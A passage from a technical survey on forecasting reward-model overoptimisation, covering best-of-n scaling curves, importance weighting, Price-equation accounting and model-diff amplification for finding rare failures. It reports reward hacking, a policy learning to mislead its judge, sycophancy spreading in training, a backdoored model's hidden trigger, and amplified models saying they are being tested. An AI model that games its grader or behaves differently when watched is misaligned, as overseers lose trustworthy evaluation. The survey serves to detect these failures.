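| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.29 | 0.90 | 5.9 | 0.88 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 2.90 | 0.37 | 8.2 | 5.3 |

Gold reward peaks above 0.999 at n = 8. The grader would look almost perfect to a tester who stopped at n = 16. The decline is clear by n = 1,000, but gold reward doesn't fall below its starting value until about n = 3,600. The formula overstates the divergence at every n because the policy has only three answers and constantly repeats them.

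Best-of-n can perform badly even when the reward model's average error is low. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs cases in which the loss grows with the square root of n. Suppose a reward model's root-mean-square error on the starting policy's answers is ε. All of that error could come from a single answer that the policy gives with probability 3/n, in which case the error on that answer would be as large as ε·√(n/3). Best-of-n has a 95% chance of drawing that answer at least once. The loss is then at least about 0.17·ε·√n, so going from 16 draws to 1,600 with the same reward model makes the loss ten times as large, provided the reward scale allows an error of that size.

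### The overoptimisation curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the best-known measurements. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements the researchers needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they held out a tenth of these for validation. They trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO.

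With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and gold reward measured from its starting value, these curves fitted the results:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

The constant α (unrelated to the accuracy figures earlier) sets how steeply gold reward rises at first, and β (not the KL penalty) sets how quickly the damage builds up. Under best-of-n, gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). Halving β while holding α fixed doubles the peak gold reward and quadruples the KL divergence at which it occurs. Under reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). The reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails for very short runs.

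The constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its parameter count. Larger reward models had a smaller β. For reinforcement learning, the same value of α fit every size, so a larger reward model mainly delayed and reduced the decline. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

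Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. This test only extrapolated best-of-n results to larger n, and it gives no way to calculate the reinforcement learning curve from the best-of-n curve.

Gao and colleagues also warned that their curves might no longer hold once policies could actively manipulate the grader. They thought their own models were too weak to do this. The Llama policy described earlier, which learned to write text that misled its judge, looks like an early example of such manipulation.

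### What later work changed

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the synthetic design with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and a larger sample of 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. They were looking for a rule for the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues had not found. As the number of comparisons M rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold reward grew linearly with √(log M), which increases by only 40% over that range. For proxies trained on noiseless labels, this fit explained 97% to 99% of the variation. A plain log M fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth.

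Their theory also explains the early part of the curve. If gold rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no policy within K nats of the starting policy can gain more than σ√(2K) on average, however good its grader. At 5.9 nats the limit is 3.4 standard deviations, and best-of-1,000 with a perfect grader gains 3.2. With M comparisons, the gain has a second limit that grows like √(log M), so the sensible amount of optimisation grows only with the logarithm of the data. Moving the policy further than that risks optimising for the proxy's mistakes.

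*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the decline to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. The paper also states a theorem that gold reward under best-of-n either moves in one direction or turns exactly once as n grows. The theorem is too broad as stated, because it allows any bounded gold reward. Suppose the example also had an excellent answer with a probability of one in ten million, a proxy reward of 5 and a gold reward of 1. Gold reward would peak near n = 8, fall to about 0.05 at n = 30,000 and then rise to nearly 1 at n = 100 million. The theorem does hold if gold reward itself changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. Even then, a curve that is still rising at the largest n tested does not show where the turn will come.

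The effect also appears in robot models. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) chose robot models' actions from up to 75 candidates, and as n grew, selection increasingly favoured candidates whose scores were too high. Choosing at random, weighted towards higher scores, helped only modestly.

Gold reward doesn't always fall, however. Wang, Du and colleagues found no fall under best-of-n sampling up to n = 256. In their reinforcement learning runs, gold reward mostly levelled off, and it fell at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. They attribute this to the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues used no such penalty in their main runs, so the two results are compatible.

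### When the preview carries over to reinforcement learning

Wang, Du and colleagues used the same policies and reward models for both methods, so their results can be compared directly. The policies and proxies had one to two billion parameters, and the gold reward was the average score from two larger reward models. The table gives the share of the gain in proxy reward that had no matching gain in gold reward. A negative share means gold reward rose more than proxy reward.

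| Policy | Reward model | Best-of-n at 4 nats | Reinforcement learning at 4 nats | Reinforcement learning at step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 24% | 14% | 41% |
| Qwen | Llama | 28% | −14% | 43% |
| Llama | Qwen | 37% | 45% | 61% |
| Llama | Llama | 34% | 17% | 66% |

At the same distance of 4 nats, best-of-n looked worse than reinforcement learning in three of the four pairings, but by the end of training, reinforcement learning's wasted share was 1.5 to 1.9 times what best-of-n had shown. Best-of-n correctly indicated that the Llama policies would waste more than the Qwen ones. It was less useful for choosing a reward model for a given policy, because it ranked the two reward models correctly for Qwen but in the wrong order for Llama, and the differences were small in both cases.

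A large part of the problem is that training moves the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n does. By step 600 the policies were 112 to 261 nats from the start. By the formula, best-of-n would need about 10^49 answers per prompt to reach the low end of that range. The gap was already visible in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, where the best-of-n policies were 1.2 to 5.2 nats from the start and the two final PPO policies were at 14 and 18.

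Best-of-n and a tilted policy can also produce different outputs when they are the same distance from the starting policy. In the three-answer example, the tilted policy at β = 0.5 and best-of-n with about 237 draws are both 0.45 nats from the start, if the divergence is calculated exactly. The tilted policy gives the exploit 5.2% of the time and the bad answer another 5.2%. Best-of-237 gives the exploit 2.3% of the time and practically never gives the bad answer. Unlike tilting and policy gradient, best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so it would return the exploit just as often whether the grader scored it 1.01 or 400. A tester should therefore check how far the winning answer outscored the others, as well as which answer won.

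Khalaf and colleagues offer a version of best-of-n that comes closer to tilting. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution, adds one, and samples that many answers. At the same average proxy reward, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the tilted policy's. But this result assumes that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Getting real scores into that form means replacing them with their ranks, which would erase the exploit's three-point lead.

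Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning look much more alike when plotted against proxy reward instead of KL divergence. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward, then reached a higher peak in gold reward. Since developers can watch proxy reward during a run, it is probably the better scale for comparing the run with the best-of-n preview. Once the policy's average proxy reward passes the highest average that best-of-n reached on the same prompts, the preview no longer covers the policy's behavior.

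Training can also change the policy's behavior, whereas best-of-n samples from the same policy on every prompt. In reinforcement learning, a behavior rewarded on one prompt can spread to others, so the next round of samples contains more of it. With the Qwen policy and Qwen reward model, formatting such as lists and headings accounted for 35% of the unearned reward at step 600. Its share was negative at step 100, and there was no sign of this effect in best-of-n.

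The same experiments included questions about invented laws, novels and companies, to test whether the policy would admit that it could not verify them. The Llama reward model gave the starting Qwen policy's invented details about the same score as its honest uncertainty. On the trained policy's answers, it scored invented details about half a standard deviation lower than honest uncertainty. But the trained policy had also learned to avoid answering ordinary factual questions, leaving 67% of them unanswered, up from 10%. Tests on the starting policy's answers would have missed the change in what the reward model rewarded.

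*The Best of N Worlds* (2025) addresses the problem that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers makes best-of-n results worse at large n. Such training evidently does not just let the policy find the same answers as best-of-n with fewer samples.

Best-of-n sampling previews training most reliably when optimisation is light and when the current policy already shows the fault fairly often. A grader whose gold reward falls at n = 16 is a poor choice for a long training run, but a good result at n = 1,000 is much weaker evidence about how that run will go. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, the best results with best-of-16 did not carry over to PPO.

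### What limits n

Each additional nat multiplies the number of answers needed by about 2.7. Going from 5.9 nats to 10 raises the number of answers per prompt from 1,000 to 60,000. Aouad and colleagues needed more than a million answers to cover 128 prompts at n = 8,192. In the three-answer example, matching the exploit rate of the policy at β = 0.25 would take about 32,000 draws per prompt.

At large n, best-of-n sampling may take at least as much compute as training a small model. One reinforcement learning run in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* generated about 307,000 answers and moved the policy by more than 100 nats. Drawing 256 answers to each of 1,000 prompts takes 256,000 answers and moves it by at most 4.5 nats. But the same pool of answers can be used to test every grader, whereas training requires a separate run for each one. In that project, scoring the best-of-n samples took 67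 GPU hours, compared with 362 for the twelve main training runs.

Best-of-n sampling can move further from the original model if it selects the best continuation every few words instead of waiting for complete answers. Beirami and colleagues report that this generally gives a similar trade-off between reward and KL divergence with a tenth as many samples. However, the grader must then score unfinished text, and a grader built for complete answers may not do this sensibly.

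## Reweighting current samples to represent a later policy

Best-of-n sampling discards all but one answer to each prompt. A tester can instead keep every answer from the current policy and change how much each one counts so that the sample represents the later policy. Statisticians call this *importance weighting*, and they call using one policy's samples to evaluate another *off-policy evaluation*. People only have to judge the answers once, and the tester can reuse their judgements for any number of later policies.

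### How the weights work

Write π for the current policy, π′ for the later one, and e(x,y) for the grader's error on an answer, meaning its proxy reward minus its gold reward. The average error under the later policy is the sum of π′(y|x)·e(x,y) over all possible answers. Multiplying and dividing each term by π(y|x) turns this into an average over the current policy's answers:

E_π′[e] = Σ π(y|x) · [π′(y|x)/π(y|x)] · e(x,y) = E_π[w·e]

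The ratio w = π′(y|x)/π(y|x) is the importance weight. The tester draws n answers from the current policy, obtains gold rewards for them and computes the plain estimator:

(1/n) Σ wᵢeᵢ

This estimate is correct on average as long as the current policy can produce every answer that the later policy can. To estimate pairwise accuracy instead, the tester replaces e with a 1 or 0 for each pair and multiplies the two answers' weights.

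If the later policy is a saved checkpoint, the tester runs each answer through both models and compares the probabilities. For a tilted policy no second model is necessary, because the starting policy's probability cancels and leaves w = exp(r/β)/Z, where Z is the rescaling sum. The grader's scores supply everything except Z, and the self-normalised estimator removes that too:

Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ

It has a small bias, which shrinks as the sample grows.

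In the three-answer example at β = 0.5, the weights are 1.28 for the good answer, 0.17 for the bad one and 517 for the exploit. The grader is wrong only about the exploit, by 4 points, so the average error under the tilted policy is 0.0001 × 517 × 4, or about 0.21. This matches the gap between the policy's mean proxy and gold rewards. The calculation uses only the starting policy's probabilities and the grader's scores.

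### Long answers and effective sample size

The calculation above uses exact probabilities. With a real sample, a few heavily weighted answers can dominate the estimate, and the usual measure of this is the *effective sample size*:

(Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size equals n when all n weights are equal and falls towards 1 when one weight is much larger than the others. It is roughly the number of answers from the later policy itself that would give an equally precise estimate.

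Large weights are almost unavoidable with language models, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the later policy makes each of 1,000 tokens 1% more likely, the weight is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. If it makes each token 1% less likely, the weight is about 0.00004. So two answers in the same sample can differ in weight by a factor of almost 500 million, even though the two policies give each token nearly the same probability.

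KL divergence limits how well reweighting can work. For a large sample of n answers with weights w, the effective sample size is close to n/E_π[w²]. The average of w² under the current policy equals the average of w under the later one, which is at least exp(KL), where KL is the later policy's divergence from the current one. The effective sample size is therefore at most about n·exp(−KL). At 5 nats, 10,000 judged answers have an effective sample size of at most about 67. If the logarithms of the weights follow a normal distribution, the factor is exp(−2·KL), and the same 10,000 answers are equivalent to less than one. The runs in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* ended at least 112 nats from the start, so a tester reweighting answers from the starting policy would need more than 10^48 of them to reach an effective sample size of one.

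### When the sample contains no exploit

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 answers from the starting policy in the example and reweights them to estimate how often the policy at β = 0.25 gives the exploit. The true share is 95.8%.

| Exploits in the sample | Chance of this | Plain estimate | Self-normalised estimate | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0% | 0% | 711 |
| One | 9% | 958% | 99.6% | 1.01 |

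The table assumes that 700 answers are good and the rest are bad. The plain estimator is correct on average, but it returns zero nine times out of ten and an impossible number in most other cases.

The effective sample size is misleading here because it is high (711) when the sample doesn't include the exploit and drops to 1 only when it does. A low value is good evidence that an estimate is unreliable, but even with a high value, the sample may be missing a kind of answer that would get a large weight.

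The average weight is a better check when the later policy exists and the tester can compute its probabilities. The true average is 1. In the sample with no exploit it is 0.04, so 96% of the later policy's probability lies on answers that the sample lacks. The check doesn't work for a tilted policy whose Z is estimated from the same sample, because the average weight is then 1 by construction. With long answers, the average will usually be well below 1, which correctly indicates poor coverage but doesn't show whether the grader misjudges the missing answers.

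### Adding a model of the grader's errors

*Doubly robust estimation* combines the weights with a cheap prediction ê(x,y) of the grader's error, perhaps from a second and stronger reward model. The tester draws m answers y′ from the later policy, which nobody has to judge, and computes

(1/m) Σ ê(xⱼ,y′ⱼ) + (1/n) Σ wᵢ[eᵢ − ê(xᵢ,yᵢ)]

The estimate is the sum of two terms. The first is the predicted error on the later policy's answers. The second corrects that prediction using the judged answers, weighted to represent the later policy. The estimate is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the weights or the predictions are right.

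If ê predicts a grader error of 3 points on the exploit when the true error is 4, then at β = 0.5 the first term averages 0.155 and the correction adds the missing 0.052. The large weight multiplies an error of 1 instead of 4, so the correction has a quarter of the plain estimator's noise. But if the tester fitted ê to the same 1,000 judged answers and none was an exploit, ê will probably predict no error, and both terms will be zero.

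The method therefore helps when ê brings in knowledge from outside the sample. It also needs answers from the later policy. Before that policy exists, the tester has to reweight the first term as well. The tester can use a much larger pool of current answers for this, because these answers need no human judgement. A pool of 30,000 would probably contain the exploit.

### Retraining a reward model with the weights

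Importance weights can also be used to change the grader. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that once the policy has changed, the ordinary reward-model estimate becomes inconsistent, so even unlimited data would not bring it to the best reward model for the current policy.

Imagine that people prefer longer answers up to 200 words and shorter ones beyond that, but the reward model can only learn "longer is better" or "longer is worse". If the starting policy writes about 100 words, the best fit is "longer is better", and even ten million more comparisons of 100-word answers wouldn't change that. Once training has pushed the policy to 400 words, the best fit is "longer is worse". If the reward model could represent people's preferences exactly, the same parameters would be best for both policies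 and the only problem would be a shortage of data, but real reward models can't be expected to be that accurate.

The remedy is to multiply each comparison's loss by

w = [πᵢ(a_w|x)/π₁(a_w|x)] · [πᵢ(a_l|x)/π₁(a_l|x)]

where a_w and a_l are the winning and losing answers, π₁ is the policy that wrote them and πᵢ is the current one. People's choice between two given answers does not depend on which policy wrote them, so their preferences cancel out of the ratio. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the weighted fit approaches the best reward model for πᵢ as the number of comparisons grows. However, their bound on its remaining error is proportional to the largest weight. For two answers like the 1,000-token one above, that weight would be about 440 million.

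They first tried the method on a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a reward model with four hidden units, where they tested the reward model directly on pairs of the policy's actions. As the policy changed, the original reward model's accuracy on these pairs fell and the true reward began to drop. Retraining with the full weights restored the accuracy, and after three rounds the policy was close to optimal.

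For language models, they retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training answers, without collecting new answers or labels. At each stage they also reset the optimiser and the value function (PPO's running estimate of the reward to expect), and penalised distance from the previous stage's policy instead of the starting policy. An eight-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard. The table gives the share of comparisons in which this gold-standard model preferred the policy's answer to the dataset's reference answer, so the results measure the policy, not the retrained grader.

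| Task and policy | DPO | PPO (GRPO for the 6.9B policy) | Corrected, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Short chatbot requests, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Short chatbot requests, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

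GRPO is a policy gradient method that compares each answer's score with those of other answers to the same prompt. The gains are large for summaries and small for chatbot requests. Only the first row is an average over several seeds. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the training labels and the final judgements, the summariser's win rate rose from 57.0% with PPO to 70.4%. With the Pythia 1B summariser, a rival method that retrains the reward model on fresh answers with synthetic labels reached 57.1%, below ordinary PPO.

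It is much less clear that the weights produced these gains. Because full weights are so noisy, Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001 in the language experiments. That turns a weight of 440 million into 1.02 and a weight of 10^−40 into 0.91, so the old comparisons counted almost equally when the reward model was retrained. In a separate set of single runs, PPO scored 59.6%, resetting alone scored 60.0%, and changing only the KL penalty scored 67.5%. The full method scored 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Powers between 0.001 and 0.03 all beat PPO, with win rates from 70.0% to 74.4% and no clear trend.

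A sharper test would keep the new penalty and the resets but retrain the reward model with every weight set to 1. A reward model retrained on the same comparisons would probably make somewhat different mistakes from the one the policy has been exploiting, which could help even without reweighting. The current evidence supports the staged recipe more than importance weighting for long text.

The method also requires the original sampling probability of every answer in the training set. A developer who collected the comparisons from their own starting policy can compute these probabilities. They may be impossible to recover for public datasets that mix answers from many models or include human writing.

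Instead of waiting for the later policy, a developer could try to fit the reward model to the tilted policy in advance. Higuchi and colleagues analyse this in their simplified setting, where the ideal weights are proportional to exp(r*/β) and r* is the true reward. Because r* is unknown, a practical version takes the weights from a frozen proxy. The proxy's errors then enter the bound and narrow the range of β for which the bound guarantees a good policy. A proxy that underrates some kind of answer will also give it too little weight in the correction.

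### The covariance forecast

For small changes in the policy, a covariance can replace the weights. Let λ = 1/β, so that λ = 0 is the starting policy and larger values mean stronger optimisation. Let s(x,y) be any trait of an answer, such as its length, the presence of an apology or the grader's error. The tilted policy satisfies

log π_λ(y|x) = log π₀(y|x) + λ·r(x,y) − log Z(λ)

The derivative of log Z with respect to λ is the average reward, so the log-probability of an answer changes at the rate r(x,y) − E_λ[r]. Answers that score above average become more likely, and the rest become less likely. Averaging the trait over these changes gives

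d E_λ[s]/dλ = E_λ[s·(r − E_λ[r])] = Cov_λ(s, r)

The average value of any trait changes at a rate equal to the trait's covariance with the reward among answers to the same prompt. For the reward itself, this covariance is the reward variance discussed earlier. Applying the same rule to the grader's error shows that errors do the most damage when they coincide with high scores.

A tester can compute this covariance from current samples alone and use it as the slope of a straight-line forecast. In the example, the exploit's covariance with the reward is 0.0001 × (4 − 0.70), or 0.00033. At β = 0.25, where λ = 4, the forecast share is 0.0001 + 4 × 0.00033, or about 0.14%, while the true share is 96%.

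The problem this time is that the covariance changes as the policy moves, since the data did include the exploit. At β = 0.5, the covariance is about 450 times as large as at the start. Recomputing it there and extending the line to β = 0.25 gives 35%, which is still far too low but high enough to be alarming. The same dependence on the current policy helps explain why Wang, Zhang and colleagues' forecasts for edited reward models failed later in training.

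Working in log-odds helps a great deal. The exploit's log-odds rise at a rate equal to its reward minus the average reward of all other answers. That rate starts at 3.3 and never falls below 3, so a straight line stays close to the true log-odds.

| β | True exploit share | Straight line in the share | Straight line in the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.04% | 0.27% |
| 0.5 | 5.2% | 0.08% | 6.8% |
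| 0.25 | 95.8% | 0.14% | 98.2% |

To make the log-odds forecast, a tester has to estimate how common the exploit is now and how far it outscores other answers, which is possible only for exploits that someone has already found. The forecast also applies to the tilted policy, which a real run may take a long time to approach.

### The Price equation

The covariance forecast is an approximation to an exact identity. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, compare the policy before and after one training update. Let ω be the importance weight between the two, the new probability of an answer divided by the old one. If the way of scoring the trait may also change, by Δs, then

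change in average trait = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω·Δs]

To prove this, we write the new average as E[ω·(s + Δs)] over the old policy's answers. Subtracting the old average E[s] gives the right-hand side because ω averages to 1. George Price derived the same equation in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average trait of a population. The first term, selection, is the change due to answers becoming more or less common. The second, transmission, is zero for any property that depends only on the text, such as whether an answer contains an apology, because the same text has the same property whichever checkpoint wrote it.

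When an update tilts the policy by a small amount δ, ω is close to 1 + δ(r − E[r]), and the selection term becomes δ·Cov(r, s), which is the covariance forecast. In real updates, learning on one prompt also carries over to others, and ω includes that effect but the reward does not. The equation can also track the grader's own error. If developers retrain the grader between two updates, the transmission term measures how much the retraining changed the average error, and the selection term measures how much the change in policy changed it.

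Soubki and colleagues use "hitchhiking" for the spread of a trait that the reward doesn't explicitly target. In their main test, a small Qwen model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with another person's suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the training condition, and a control group had no suggestions. To measure sycophancy, they showed the model 512 questions with two different wrong suggestions each and checked whether its answer followed the suggestion.

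Models trained with suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time ended with almost no sycophancy, as did the control group, which answered 99% of questions correctly without a hint. At 50%, one run in three ended up following nearly every wrong suggestion, and at both 75% and 90%, two in three did. The grader made no mistakes, but following suggestions earned reward often enough during training to produce this behavior. A grader can therefore score every answer correctly and still produce a faulty policy.

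Averaged over seeds, the selection term summed over 100 updates matched the change in sycophancy to within 0.016 in every condition. The sum works where a single long-range weight would fail, because neighbouring policies are close together and the researchers drew new samples at each update. But they could compute ω only after each update, and they describe the equation as an accounting mechanism that does not forecast future training. With the same starting model, reward and hint accuracy, some runs became sycophantic and others did not, depending on the seed, which suggests that a forecast based on those facts alone could at best give a probability of sycophancy.

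A second test tracked 15 internal features of a two-billion-parameter model during 20 updates on arithmetic word problems. The researchers trained only the layers above the one they measured, which kept the transmission term at zero. The predicted and observed changes per update had a correlation of 0.98. Each feature's correlation with reward before training generally predicted which direction it would move, but not how far. Most of the movement was over by steps 3 to 5, while the share of correct answers kept rising.

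Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework is meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can change those pressures instead of suppressing the trait. The researchers tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines.

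### What a tester can know before an update

Some of these quantities require only the current policy and the grader, while others require the policy that training will produce.

| Quantity | What it requires | Available before the update? |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance of a trait with the reward | Current answers and their scores | Yes |
| Weights for a tilted policy | Current answers and their scores | Yes |
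| Weights for a real later policy, including ω | The later policy's probabilities for current answers | No |
| Transmission term | The new way of scoring the trait, as well as ω | No |
| Average weight as a check on coverage | The later policy's probabilities for current answers | No |

Once the later policy exists, a tester could sample from it directly. Reweighting then saves only the work of judging new answers, which matters if people are the judges but hardly at all if the gold reward is another model.

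Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a forecast for real runs that relies mostly on measurements from before training. Let p be the share of answers that show a behaviour, L its log-odds, and g the amount by which its reward exceeds that of the alternatives, measured in standard deviations among answers to the same prompt. Then

dL/dt ≈ 2·c·g·p(1 − p)

where t is training time and c is a constant for the training recipe. Reflection AI measured p and g at step 0 from a few dozen groups of scored answers. It fitted c on one completed run and reused it for others.

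A version of the equation for reward predicted how much each reward component would gain across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79. The correlation was 0.46 when the only predictor was the best score the starting policy could reach in several attempts. This result does not test the graders' accuracy, because it concerns gains in the reward that training maximised. The behaviour equation also predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions, and the developers used such predictions to design filters and reward changes to counter rigid templates and unnecessary formatting.

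The factor p(1 − p) makes rare behaviours grow slowly at first, as in Shang and colleagues' equations. If g stays constant, a behaviour that starts in one in 10,000 answers takes about 93 times as long to reach half of all answers as one that starts in one in 100. A sample of a few dozen groups of answers at step 0 would very likely miss the rarer behaviour, and the forecast would then leave it out.

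## Sampling from an extrapolated model

Extrapolation produces new answers, whereas reweighting only changes how much the current policy's own answers count. The tester takes two copies of the model, one from before training and one from partway through, enlarges the difference between them and samples from the result. If training has slightly raised the chance of some bad behaviour, enlarging the change may make that behaviour common enough to find in a few dozen samples. The grader can then score those samples long before the real policy would produce them. The method assumes that training will keep changing the model in roughly the same direction.

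A tester can enlarge the change in the model's logits or in its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts.

### Extrapolating logits

To extrapolate logits, the tester runs both models on the same text and combines their scores for every possible next token:

amplified = after + α·(after − before)

Setting α = 0 gives the current model, and setting α = 1 doubles the change that training has made so far. The tester draws a token from the amplified logits, adds it to the text and runs both models again for the next one. This takes about twice the memory and computing time of ordinary sampling.

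Suppose the next token can only be "Sorry", which opens a refusal, or "Sure", which opens a harmful answer. Before training, the logit for "Sorry" is 9 points higher, and a little training cuts its lead to 8. The amplified lead is 8 − α.

| Model | Lead of "Sorry" | Chance of "Sure" |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9 | 0.012% |
| Current (α = 0) | 8 | 0.034% |
| α = 5 | 3 | 4.7% |
| α = 10 | −2 | 88% |
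| α = 20 | −12 | over 99.99% |

A few thousand samples would not reveal the change from 0.012% to 0.034%, but at α = 5 the harmful opening appears in about one sample in 21. The rate depends heavily on α. At α = 20 the model nearly always complies, although the real training run might stop well short of that.

For whole answers, the operation has an exact meaning. If the current policy is the tilted policy at β, its probability for an answer divided by the starting policy's is exp(r/β)/Z. Raising this ratio to the power α and multiplying by the current probability gives

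π_β(y|x)·[π_β(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]^α ∝ π₀(y|x)·exp((1 + α)·r(x,y)/β)

which is the tilted policy at β/(1 + α). Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, derived this relation so that developers could try out weaker KL penalties without retraining. They report that their extrapolated models behaved very similarly to models retrained at the corresponding penalty.

In the three-answer example, the policy at β = 1 appears to behave well, with the exploit making up only 0.25% of answers. Extrapolating it with α = 3 produces exactly the policy at β = 0.25, where the exploit makes up 95.8% of answers. For a 95% chance of seeing the exploit, a tester would need about 1,200 samples from the policy at β = 1, but only one or two from the extrapolated policy.

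Real language models write one token at a time, and amplifying each token separately only approximates this result. Suppose the exploit opens with the same token as the bad answer. By β = 1, training has made that opening rarer, because it usually leads to the bad answer. Token-by-token amplification makes it rarer still, so the extrapolated model gives the exploit only 0.8% of the time instead of 95.8%. The approximation gives too little probability to openings that usually lead to poor answers but occasionally to very high-scoring ones, and many exploits plausibly have such openings.

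### Model diff amplification

Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), by Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath, uses the logit formula to look for side effects of training. In their most relevant test, they followed OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether each answer is right. They used a single prompt asking for something harmful to say to one's parents about a birthday party.

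Before the run, the model refused in all 50,000 samples. After 5% of the run, it still refused in all 50,000 ordinary samples, but with amplification it complied in 1 of 25. In ordinary sampling, it complied in 1 of 300 samples after 30% of the run and 1 of 100 at the end. Amplification therefore revealed a real change before it appeared in ordinary samples.

The amplified samples used α = 20. If logits moved by the same amount at every step, a checkpoint at 5% of the run would need α = 19 to reach the end, so this setting is close to a straight-line forecast of the final model. Read as a forecast, it was four times too high. Goodfire warns that amplification overestimates how common a behaviour is and recommends using it to find behaviours, not to measure them. The right α also changes during a run, because as the difference between the models grows, the same α shifts the samples further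 and eventually makes them incoherent.

Compliant answers may have been possible from the start, even where ordinary sampling found none. Both methods sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes unlikely tokens rarer, and drew only from the most likely tokens that together held 95% of the probability. An opening like "Sure" in the table above would never appear under this rule, however many samples the tester drew. The comparison is still fair because the same rule applied to every checkpoint. Since the finished model did comply on this one prompt, the test can't be used to estimate how often amplification would raise a false alarm.

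In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. The resulting model gave harmful answers to an unrelated question about a marriage roughly 1 time in 10,000. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised this to 1 in 30. The third experiment used a model with a hidden trigger that made it repeat a hateful phrase. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in 1 of 5,000 samples, and amplification with α = 1 raised this to 1 in 50. The useful value of α ranged from 0.3 to 20 across the three small experiments.

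The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes using the method on a much larger model. Anthropic amplified the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and both an earlier snapshot and its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. In artificial scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct, the amplified version said more often, and earlier, that it was being tested. It was also blunter, which Anthropic attributes to training against sycophancy. Anthropic suggests that such training could lead to rudeness if taken too far. This forecast of overoptimisation is based on the policy's behaviour. A test of the grader would also have checked whether the blunt answers received high rewards.

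### From an amplified rate to a real one

A tester who finds an exploit by amplification will want to know how common it would be without amplification. *Logit Path Extrapolation*, a method from 2026, estimates this by measuring the behaviour where it is common and following the trend to where it is rare. It needs a second, less safe version of the model. With s for the position between the two,

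logits(s) = s·(tested model) + (1 − s)·(less safe model)

The tester samples answers at several values of s, counts the harmful ones at each, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the harmful rate, and extends the line to s = 1, the tested model. A straight line is reasonable because in the two-token example the log-odds change linearly with s, and for small probabilities the log-odds nearly equal the logarithm of the probability. The curve flattens near 100%, so the tester leaves out any value of s where more than half the answers are harmful.

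Logit Path Extrapolation was tested on Qwen 3 4B and a copy of it edited to stop refusing. The test used harmful requests that the original model had refused 100 times in a row, and the goal was to identify which of them it would accept at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method did this as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer samples. This reduction applies to separating riskier requests from safer ones, which is easier than accurately estimating how often the model accepts each request.

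Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tested a related method against direct counts. They started with versions of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to write secure code and amplified in reverse, away from the secure version, until insecure code was common. Their method needs human or automatic judgements at only one value of α. It estimates the slope of the line from the failures found there, by averaging how quickly the log-probability of each failure changes with α. The estimate for any other value α′ is then

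P(α′) = P(α)·exp[(α′ − α)·slope]

In one batch, 124 of 1,024 samples (12%) failed at α = 4.5. The estimated failure rate at α = 0 would be about 0.004% with a slope of 1.8 and about 0.009% with a slope of 1.6, so a small error in the slope changes the estimate by more than a factor of two.

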